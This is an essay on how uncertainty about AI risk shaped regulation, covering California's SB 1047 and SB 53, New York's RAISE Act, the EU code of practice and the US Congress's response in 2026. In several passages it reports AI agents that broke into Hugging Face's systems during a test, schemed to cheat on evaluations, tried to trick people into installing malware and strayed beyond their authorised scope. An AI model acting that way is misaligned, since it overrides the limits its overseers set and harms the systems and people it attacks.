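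The argument for delay is strongest for rules that are hard to undo. Once a law sets a threshold, companies hire staff to comply with it and auditors earn a living checking compliance. Both groups then have a reason to defend the rule even if it turns out to be useless. Legislators may believe they have dealt with the problem and move on. Large companies can afford the paperwork better than small ones, and Lofgren and Eshoo feared that large companies would also use their influence over regulators to protect their position. Bommasani and colleagues say there is no solid evidence behind the computing thresholds in the EU's AI Act and the US executive order on AI then in force.

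They also want researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger AI poses beyond that of existing technologies such as search engines. Suppose 10% of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory task with a search engine and 12% can do it with an AI model. Even a perfect law on AI models would only reduce the share who succeed from 12% to 10%. Controls on the sale of biological materials might also stop many of the remaining 10%. Lofgren and Eshoo favoured federal rules of roughly that kind.

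Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that governments should depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote him as part of a broad coalition whose members don't always agree. Bailey (2024), in *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer AI Policies*, similarly defends the veto as caution that could lead to more pragmatic rules.

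Bommasani and colleagues recommend acting in the meantime, through early-warning systems, reports of misuse, and a blueprint that matches possible developments to policy responses. Two legislators who disagree about whether AI will soon make large cyberattacks easier could still agree today on what to do if a test shows that it can.

A later version of the argument appeared in *Science* in July 2025. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* presents it as advice on how policymakers can build evidence now. The *Science* paper's 20 authors want governments to require more disclosure from major AI companies, encourage testing before release and protect outside researchers from legal action. They also acknowledge that people have sometimes used evidence-based policy to justify inaction.

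### Who produces the evidence

Casper and colleagues reply that a high bar is unfair because the available evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can easily train a model to stop making openly prejudiced statements, for example, but subtler prejudice in its associations persists.

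Waiting doesn't correct this kind of bias. Suppose a company runs ten safety tests, three of which reveal a dangerous ability, and it publishes the seven reassuring results and one of the other three. A regulator sees a problem in one test out of eight instead of three out of ten. If the company selects its results the same way next year, the regulator will have twice as many results but will still underestimate how often the tests reveal a dangerous ability.

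A good safety record can also be uninformative about rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it broke apart on its tenth launch in 1986. A shuttle with a one-in-four chance of failing on each launch would still have a 7.5% chance of nine successes in a row, so Challenger's record could not rule out a risk that high.

Industry funding adds to the problem. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that most academic computer scientists in its sample had at some time received money from large technology companies or worked for them. They add that five of the 17 signatories of the 2024 call had business ties that the call did not disclose. The signatories later added a general notice about unlisted affiliations, and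 the *Science* version names specific ones. Such ties are a reason to examine the argument carefully, but they don't refute it.

Bias can also lead people to overstate risk. Executives may exaggerate their models' powers to attract investors, and researchers whose funders worry about catastrophe have reasons to look for danger. Casper and colleagues say much less about these pressures. Compulsory disclosure would help counter them too, because outsiders could check alarming claims as well as reassuring ones.

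Casper and colleagues argue that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI. But they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, which govern how developers work, for instance by making them assess risks and report incidents. They list 15 measures that would produce evidence. By their count, the EU had nine of these fully in place in February 2025, and the United States had one, a government AI safety institute.

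Senate Bill 1047 contained at least seven of the 15 measures, including internal risk assessments, published safety plans, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Its release ban was substantive, so Lofgren's objection to that part was strong. But the veto also blocked the parts that would have supplied evidence.

Casper and colleagues may underestimate the burden of process rules. They call the downside of registering a few extra models practically negligible, which is plausible for registration but less so for annual audits. They also concede that the information these rules produce could lead to stricter rules later, but argue that this is how democracy should work.

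### Tobacco and fossil fuels

Other industries have used calls for more evidence to hold off regulation. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how tobacco companies, and later opponents of climate policy, promoted doubt about science that threatened them. In 1954, American tobacco companies placed an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers promising to support research into smoking and health. An executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". A 1998 plan drafted at the American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry association, defined victory partly as getting average citizens to recognise uncertainties in climate science. By then, Exxon's own scientists had been forecasting global warming with considerable accuracy for two decades.

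Some of the same people took part in the campaigns over both tobacco and global warming. The physicist Frederick Seitz helped the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds distribute research money and later disputed the evidence on global warming.

Casper and colleagues print three unattributed quotations and invite readers to guess which one is about AI. A cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The physicist Fred Singer wrote in 1990 that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action". The third, from the Democrats' 2024 letter to Newsom, is the one about AI, and it sounds much like the others.

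A complaint about thin evidence may be true, so similar wording doesn't make the cases alike. The doctor testified a year after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. No comparable finding exists for catastrophic risk from AI. Concerned and sceptical forecasters still disagreed greatly about it after long discussions, and many sceptics are academics with no obvious reason to mislead. Several leading AI companies also say publicly that their products could be dangerous, which tobacco companies did not do at the time.

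The climate debate of 1990 is a closer match. In its first report, published that year, the IPCC was certain that emissions would warm the planet, but said that natural variability could account for much of the warming observed so far. Governments had a well-founded prediction that observations had not yet conclusively confirmed. AI policymakers have less to go on, because predictions of AI risk have no equivalent of the established physics that climate scientists relied on.

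Despite these differences, AI companies facing regulation, like the tobacco companies before them, hold much of the relevant information and benefit from delay, whether the doubts are sincere or manufactured. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, because the same demand for a new medicine delays the product instead of the safeguard.

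### Telling a sincere request from stalling

Someone who sincerely wants better evidence should be able to name what would be enough, including how large an effect it must show. Take the novices again, 10% of whom succeed with a search engine. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from a success rate of p₁ to one of p₂, a trial needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

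people in each group. If AI raises the success rate to 20%, about 200 people per group are enough. If it raises the rate only to 12%, the trial needs about 3,800. A legislator who asks for proof of marginal risk without naming a size can dismiss the first trial as inconclusive and ask for the second, which nobody may be able to afford.

Neither Lofgren nor Newsom named a result that would have changed their minds. The 2024 call did set milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, but Casper and colleagues argue that they are too vague for anyone to tell when researchers have reached them. They add that an existing database of AI risks arguably already meets the taxonomy milestone.

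Supporting evidence collection is another good sign, as long as the industry concerned doesn't control it. Tobacco companies paid for a lot of research, much of it on other possible causes of disease. Newsom does fairly well on this test, because he commissioned an outside analysis and later signed a disclosure law. Lofgren's record is mixed. She and Eshoo had backed federal research on AI risk and praised the bill's reporting and whistleblower provisions, yet they urged the Assembly to reject it. They could instead have asked Wiener to drop the release ban and keep the provisions they liked.

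A sincere critic should also hold claims about the harms of regulation to the same standard of evidence. Lofgren wanted scientific evidence of catastrophe, but when she warned that companies might leave California or withhold models there, she offered one example, Meta's decision not to release certain models in Europe. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, so companies could not avoid it by moving away. Supporters should meet the same standard when they promise that a law will not slow innovation.

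A deadline also helps. Legislators could postpone a release ban for a year, require companies to give independent testers access in the meantime, and agree beforehand which result would bring the ban into force. Agreeing on a result is harder for loss of control than for biological weapons, because there may be no test that both sides would accept. A legislator who accepts only an actual loss of control as proof may be sincere, but the law would then come too late to prevent it.

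## Which framings of uncertainty have accompanied precautionary measures?

The doubts that opponents raised against Senate Bill 1047 have also accompanied measures that governments and companies adopted, but in those cases people drew different conclusions from them. An international group of scientists compared the downsides of waiting with those of acting early. California's advisers treated ignorance as a reason to make companies disclose more. Some AI companies promised extra safeguards for any model they could not clear through testing.

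### The evidence dilemma

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* often gave no confident view and left policymakers to judge how much "prudence and caution" ambiguous risks called for. In the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) called this choice an evidence dilemma. Early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", while waiting "could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible", for instance if capabilities advanced suddenly.

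Stating the downsides of acting early and of waiting in one sentence changes what a legislator has to justify. Someone who says "the evidence isn't good enough yet" usually treats waiting as having no downside, whereas the dilemma presents it as a choice with risks of its own. But the dilemma doesn't establish which downside is greater. The earlier timing example needed a probability that the harm would come before the evidence, and the dilemma doesn't include one. Ministers can therefore quote its first half to support waiting or its second half to support acting.

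The wording also changed in the 2026 edition, where Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can mean "entrenching ineffective interventions", or even harmful ones, and that waiting can leave society "vulnerable". Early action now sounds worse than it did in 2025, and waiting sounds less final, because the description of the dilemma no longer includes mitigation becoming impossible. This is odd because the same edition reports growing evidence for several of the risks, including AI's use in real cyberattacks. The change may only be editorial, but an official who read only the summaries could conclude that the case for acting early had weakened.

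Neither edition recommends policies. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the 2026 edition, and those governments want very different laws. The contributors disagree as well. The 2026 advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, and the writers include Rishi Bommasani, who led the 2024 call for a high standard of evidence, and Stephen Casper, who criticised it. These groups could probably have agreed on only a very weak recommendation, if any. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that the gap between capabilities and safeguards "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". Speaking for himself and not as chair, he added that countries had a rational interest in an international agreement.

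The report by Bengio and colleagues is not binding, so ministers can praise it without changing their policies. In his foreword to the 2026 edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that countries must address the evidence gaps "alongside innovation". Australia's industry department draws a precautionary conclusion in its online introduction to the report, though this has no legal force. It says that AI progress could stall, continue or accelerate by 2030, so developers and policymakers need "appropriate risk management practices".

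Britain is the clearest counterexample, since its government commissioned the report and still provides the secretariat. In late 2023 the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told a committee of MPs about the planned "state of the science" report and then said that "rushing to legislate will not help anybody", according to the UK Parliament transcript. Her Labour successors at first took a different position, agreeing in January 2025 that AI-specific legislation was necessary and promising a consultation on binding rules for the most powerful models (SCL, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, 2025). Twelve days after SCL's article, Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, sent the same committee the first full report with a letter that began with economic growth.

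Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* reports that the government had still not proposed an AI bill eighteen months after the election, and that Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, had ruled out a "big all-encompassing bill". In February 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the new edition of the International AI Safety Report gave governments the evidence "to take the right decisions today" (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). In April an MP or peer asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan answered that most AI should be regulated at the point of use and that the job of the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, was to "build an evidence base" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).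 The government's AI update of September 2026 still listed no frontier AI bill.

### Ignorance as a reason to collect evidence

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* quotes the dilemma in full and, unlike the international report, argues that the gaps in the evidence are themselves a reason for rules that produce evidence. It proposes that companies publish information about their models and that the state protect whistleblowers, give outside evaluators legal protection and collect reports of harm after release. It does not endorse a particular bill.

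Companies know much that legislators don't, so the argument for disclosure is stronger when there is less public evidence. This makes it harder for critics to oppose disclosure on the grounds that the evidence is thin. The report's motto is "trust but verify" because someone else needs to check a company's own account.

The report defends its use of evidence other than observed harm by saying that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. This comparison makes forecasts of losing control of AI look better supported than they are. Physicists had a well-tested theory of fission and still set off a test device in New Mexico before anyone used the bomb in war, while no comparable theory or test supports the AI forecasts.

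Much of the argument rests on three historical cases, including the internet. Its designers built it for a small community of trusted users, although researchers were already writing about computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 a student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program to count connected machines. It copied itself out of his control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. By the time governments and companies understood the problem, the insecure design was too widespread to replace. The lesson drawn for AI is that a good opportunity to build in safety can pass. The estimate of the cost of missing that opportunity is shaky, though. One sentence gives the cost as "millions of dollars annually" in the United States, and the next puts consumers' losses at 0.9% to 4.1% of GDP, which would be at least $250 billion a year.

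The tobacco case is about companies withholding information. When Congress required a health warning on cigarette packs in the 1960s, the industry lobbied for a single mild line and fought a South Dakota bill that would have required a skull and crossbones. Smokers got the rest of the companies' evidence mostly through lawsuits, which ended in a 1998 settlement worth more than $200 billion over 25 years. The report uses the oil industry to show the need for independent checks. The industry's association commissioned a study in 1968 that linked carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas, yet it told the public in 1980 that there was little to worry about.

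*The California Report* says that AI companies need not resemble these industries. Its choice of cases is a bigger weakness. In all three, the people who wanted early action turned out to be right, and the shorter examples (pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts) are regulations that worked. The report includes no feared danger that failed to appear and no early rule that did harm, so its cases show how delay can go wrong but not how often it does. The report is more careful about the present, saying that the costs of inaction would be extremely high if those who fear the most extreme risks are right, but adding that "we are uncertain if they will be".

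California turned this argument into law three months later. According to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*, Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 53 in February 2025 and said he was "closely monitoring" the working group writing the report. At first, the bill mainly protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. He added the disclosure requirements in July, after the final report appeared.

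The law's opening findings, in AGORA's copy, give no probability of catastrophe. They state only that "there is concern" that advanced systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks", which is as vague as the statements that reduced trust in scientists in experiments. The vagueness matters less here because the law requires so little. Besides the published frameworks and incident reports described earlier, large developers must send the state's emergency office a summary, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risk from models they use internally. From 2027 the office must publish anonymised annual figures on incidents, and another department must advise each year on whether the law still covers the right models.

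The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the bill a "very light-touch approach" because it sets no standard for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company could in principle comply by publicly disclosing that it does very little.

New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to that of California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has since enacted its own frontier safety law, Senate Bill 315. *The California Report* had described bills under discussion in Illinois and New York in 2025 as sharing its goal of transparency and including annual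 outside audits.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further than either of the first two state laws. It explains how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Since August 2025, the Act has required providers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate what the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) calls "possible systemic risks".

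| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside check on the company | None required; the company must say how far it used outsiders | A new office in the state's financial regulator | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |
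| Rule against a dangerous release | None | None | Signatories promise to proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (under the AI Act) |

The code is also the most explicit about precaution. Its safety chapter invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet fully assess, and it requires signatories to include a safety margin in their risk thresholds in case their tests are wrong. A company that is unsure of a test must therefore act at a lower level of measured danger, whereas under the state laws it only has to do more paperwork.

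Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026), some of whom are from the EU's AI Office, ask in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* how tests can be informative without becoming an excessive burden. Khutsishvili (2025), in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months late, amid speculation about industry lobbying. Companies don't have to sign the code, and Meta refused to.

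### "Cannot rule out"

A government or company can also reverse the burden of proof, so that doubt about a model counts against releasing it without safeguards. Suppose a company has decided that a model needs special safeguards if it raises novices' success at a dangerous laboratory task by 10 percentage points or more. In a trial, 10% of novices succeed without the model and 16% with it. With about 135 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the rise is −2 to 14 points. The company can release the model as it is if critics must show that the rise reaches the threshold. But if the company must show that it doesn't, it has to add the safeguards, because a rise of 10 points or more is still plausible.

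With about 960 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval narrows to between 3 and 9 points, and the company can leave the safeguards off under either rule. So a company that believes its model is safe has a reason to pay for the larger trial if it bears the burden of proof, but a small, noisy trial suits it better if critics bear that burden.

The phrase "cannot rule out" does not lead to precaution without a threshold for action set in advance, because it applies to almost any disaster. In January 2025, Yoshua Bengio added a late note to the International AI Safety Report about o3, a new OpenAI model with much better test scores. He wrote that there was no information "to confirm nor rule out" major new risks. The report sets no thresholds, so the note led to a call for more research.

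Four months later Anthropic reached a similar judgement about Claude Opus 4 and had to act, because its policy already required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to *The California Report*, Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" in February 2025 that its next model would need these safeguards, and in May it added them to Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google allowed for doubt by setting an "early warning" alert below the level it considered critical, and its Gemini 2.5 Pro model set off the alert for cyberattacks that spring.

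The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels. Models rated "High" need safeguards before release, and models rated "Critical" also need them during development, because they might do serious harm inside the company or if stolen. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biological risk, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system met the definition. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* explains that OpenAI did the same for that model's cybersecurity risk in February 2026.

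On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the higher level, Critical, for cybersecurity. Reuters, in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September OpenAI firmly designated Astra as Critical, its first designation at that level, and limited the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

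The reversed burden thus changed how OpenAI worked on Astra and who could use which parts of it, but customers still began to get the model less than four weeks after the first warning. Doubt may not have been the only cause of the August controls, because OpenAI had learned in July of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of evidence of a fault, rather than doubt, after internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

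Companies made all these decisions without a legislative vote. Unlike a drug company, OpenAI did not have to convince a regulator. It chose the threshold, ran the tests, judged the results and kept the right to change the rules.

Anthropic's policy of February 2026 shows how easily a company can take back such a promise. The company had earlier pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The uncertainty about its models remained, but Anthropic had changed its view of what a pause would achieve while rivals carried on. The players who hold back their contributions when others may not give face the same problem.

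California law gives these private thresholds some legal force. Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities. A developer that promises safeguards whenever it cannot rule out a danger, and then ignores the promise, may be breaking the law. But it can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

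### Did the framing lead to the measure?

The link between framing and precaution is fairly direct for the companies, because they had already set their rules. Anthropic had promised protection for models above a certain level and decided to resolve doubt in favour of caution, so its judgement about Opus 4 determined whether that protection applied. In the EU, legislators adopted the AI Act in 2024, a year before the code appeared, so the code's precautionary language cannot have persuaded them to impose the duties, though it may have influenced how strictly companies have to carry them out.

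California is harder to judge. The sponsors and the governor present the law as the result of expert advice. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *What They Are Saying* says the bill "enacts recommendations" of the working group, and the Office of the Governor of California (2025) calls it "responsive" to them. *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025), from Economic Security Project, which supported the bill, describes the law the same way. The law's text partly supports this account, since several of its findings copy the report's principles almost word for word.

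The report names whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as "key instruments" for transparency. The law's finding copies this sentence but leaves out third-party evaluations. Mentioning them would have been awkward because, according to the committee's analysis, the legislature had dropped the bill's requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 "to address opposition concerns". The legislature had also limited most reportable incidents to those that actually cause harm, made assessments of internal models confidential, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

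Audits and near-miss reports were among the first provisions dropped, although the state would learn far more from an audit than from a company's own summary, and a report of a near miss arrives earlier than a report of a death. If ignorance had been the main reason for the law, its sponsors should have defended the provisions that produce the most information. The uncertainty argument seems to have determined what type of law California passed, but its requirements were largely shaped by opponents' objections.

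The argument probably helped in one respect, because Newsom now had the analysis he had found missing in 2024, and Fei-Fei Li, one of the leaders of that analysis, had opposed the earlier bill. When he signed the new bill, the report's leaders said it moved California towards their "trust but verify" principles. Meta called the bill "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Yet Meta would have found a bill without audits or a release ban easier to accept whatever reasons the sponsors gave, and some trade associations opposed even this one.

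New York's experience suggests that the mildness of the measures mattered more than the framing. Legislatures in California in 2024 and New York in 2025 passed release bans, and the governor stopped the ban in each state. Legislators were evidently willing to vote for stronger measures while the evidence was uncertain. California's use of the dilemma isn't independent support for the framing either, because Bommasani and Scott Singer, who led the writing of the California report, also wrote for the international one, and Bengio reviewed the California draft.

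The sponsors have since asked for more than their laws contain. In September 2026, the lead legislators behind the three state laws published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They call those laws the strongest in the country "so far" and urge AI companies to agree on a common limit to the pace of development, with outsiders checking that they keep to it. They expect AI to advance faster than governments can act. The legislators wrote after a summer of alarming incidents, so they may have wanted less in 2025 than they do now. But Wiener had already tried for audits and a release ban in 2024, so he, at least, probably settled for disclosure because it could pass.

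## Did incidents move lawmakers where expert warnings had not?

Expert warnings that AI could cause human extinction drew wide political attention in 2023 and again in September 2026. The experts had no serious incident to point to in 2023, but the 2026 warnings came weeks after AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a site where developers share models and code. Congress reacted with much more alarm the second time, but by early December 2026 it had not passed a law on catastrophic risk from AI.

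### The 2023 statement and the Bletchley summit

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023. The signatories, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Because the statement included no probability, date or proposal, officials could agree with it and still do what they already preferred.

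Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, assured the public that his government was "looking very carefully" at the matter. A week later he announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement to the European Parliament and proposed a global panel on AI modelled on the IPCC.

In the United States, President Joe Biden's administration obtained voluntary commitments from seven AI companies that July to safety measures, including testing by outside experts. On 30 October Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. The statement was at most part of the reason, because the White House had already met company heads in early May, and much of the order concerned discrimination, privacy and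 jobs.

Sunak treated uncertainty as a reason to put off legislation. In a speech on 26 October he said that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI, but that people need not lose sleep over it. He asked how anyone could write sensible laws "for something we don't yet fully understand", and announced a government institute to test new models.

The summit opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November. In the Bletchley Declaration, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They cited AI's "rapid and uncertain rate of change" as a reason to understand the risks quickly, but placed no duties on companies. In London that day, the American vice president, Kamala Harris, argued that AI was already causing harm that was existential for its victims, such as an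 older person who loses health cover because of a faulty algorithm.

So officials were willing to endorse a warning without a probability or an incident, as long as the response was mostly research and voluntary promises. Congress held forums with experts and executives. According to the Wall Street Journal article *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, carried by Hindustan Times, such efforts never got beyond basic proposals and road maps. Biden's order was binding, but Donald Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

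### The break-in and the September warnings

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had taken part in the break-in. METR, a research nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems threaten society, reported on 26 August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

The political response was modest for about seven weeks. Several members of Congress wrote to OpenAI for details, according to CNA's *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, a Reuters report. In early August the Trump administration introduced a voluntary security review of advanced models before release. On 3 September Bores and colleagues, the sponsors of the state frontier AI laws, published their joint statement, which called the summer's incidents a "warning shot". They described agents that schemed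 to cheat on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software, but gave no probability of catastrophe.

Five days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic and that several current employees backed him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the risk at more than 10% within a decade, and his estimate spread along with Coxon's post. Within three days dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. CNA describes the reaction as broader than the response to earlier warnings from staff at the two companies.

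The posts contained almost no new evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. Geoffrey Hinton and many of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 had already given similar figures, so a lawmaker who had been following those figures had little reason to change their mind. This time, though, people inside a leading company stated the risk plainly, one of them at a financial cost, soon after AI agents had escaped from a test.

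Politicians and AI companies responded quickly. On 9 September Representative Anna Paulina Luna called for a special session of Congress on AI, Senator Ted Cruz discussed the warnings on television, and Senator Josh Hawley told OpenAI that his subcommittee was investigating the break-in. OpenAI said the same day that it wanted mandatory national safety rules. On 10 September Trump said he had no concerns about extinction. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay on 12 September urging companies to improve their models more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against emergency legislation on 13 September. The next day Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators.

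### The reasons politicians gave

| Politician | Response | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Mark Kelly (Democrat) | Restrictions on AI companies | Prevent bad outcomes before they happen; the companies want rules |
| Representative Luna (Republican) | A special session of Congress | The country's future, with no particular risk named |
| Senator Cruz (Republican) | A law on catastrophic risks | Coxon's account, and an estimate of 10–20% from Musk |
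| Senator Schumer (Democrat) | A classified briefing, and a law if Trump did not act | Louder warnings, Chinese access to chips, cyberattacks |
| Senator Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Compulsory testing with government experts | Nuclear and biological threats that AI makes possible |
| Senator Hawley (Republican) | Liability for AI companies | Harm done by AI agents |
| President Trump (Republican) | No new regulation | Competition with China, and doubt about the risk |
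| Speaker Johnson (Republican) | No emergency session | Competition with China |

Only Cruz cited a probability among his reasons. According to Libertatea's *Avertismentul care îngrozește omenirea*, a Romanian article that relays The Guardian, he said he had read Coxon's whole thread and found it extremely worrying. It reminded him that Musk had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10–20% on Cruz's podcast in 2025. Cruz had known that estimate for a year, but it seems to have mattered more to him after Coxon, an insider, made it vivid.

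However, Cruz did not fully trust Coxon. He and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, shared posts questioning whether Coxon was coordinating with nonprofits that give to liberal causes, though Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Giving up shares may persuade people that a witness isn't after money, but they can still suspect him of having a political aim.

Kelly makes the most clearly precautionary argument. In ABC15's *Sen. Mark Kelly talks about AI concerns and possible solutions*, he says Congress has to "mitigate for bad outcomes before they actually happen". That argument requires no precise estimate of the risk. He also points out that the companies have started asking for rules.

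At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley said he did not know whether AI was an existential threat, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He still wanted companies to pay when recklessly designed agents crash a hospital's systems or shut down a bank. An incident like the break-in is enough to justify such a law, even if experts disagree about extinction. But liability is a weak defence against the largest harms, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth and nobody could sue after an extinction.

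Other politicians found the warnings off-putting. A senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that people who make "extreme predictions" usually undermine their own credibility, but the Democrat still supported a select committee on AI. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) describes Republicans who dismissed the warnings as a money grab. In early October, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates warned that AI could lead to "a billion deaths". Senators were again divided, and some called the warning fearmongering (Fox News' *GOP senators skeptical of Bill Gates’ ‘fearmongering’ AI warning* (2026)).

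### The Senate bill

Cruz and Klobuchar both placed their hopes in a bill on catastrophic risks that Klobuchar was writing with John Thune, the Republican leader of the Senate. Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while", so Coxon can't have prompted it. Thune may also have started before the break-in.

The alarm in September put pressure on the negotiators but did not produce a bill. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill the following week. In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) reported a day later that they disagreed over how far it should go.

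The senators were considering a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This would have put part of the burden of proof on the companies. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

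By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the parties had not agreed on the bill and that no committee could take it up before the election. He blamed the lack of agreement, so better evidence about the risk might not have kept the bill on schedule.

*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. One of the Senate's last votes before the election was on a modest bill about data centres and electricity costs. The House had passed it by 417 votes to 3, but it won only 57 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate, where Democrats called it too weak (Associated Press, *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers Take Final Votes*, 2026).

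### China, the "hoax" and the White House accord

Trump and Johnson both argued that regulation could cause the United States to lose its lead over China. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* quotes Johnson's prediction that if Congress "just races in" with an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". Someone who accepts that AI might cause a catastrophe can still make this argument, because it concerns the harm that acting could do. Trump also doubted the danger. He posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and by mid-September he had dismissed the warnings as a "hoax". More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the broadcaster MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026).

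Competition with China isn't always an argument against precaution. When Schumer asked about AI testing, he also asked about Chinese access to advanced chips. Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted urgent talks with China on guardrails for AI. Such guardrails would answer Johnson's objection if both countries kept to them.

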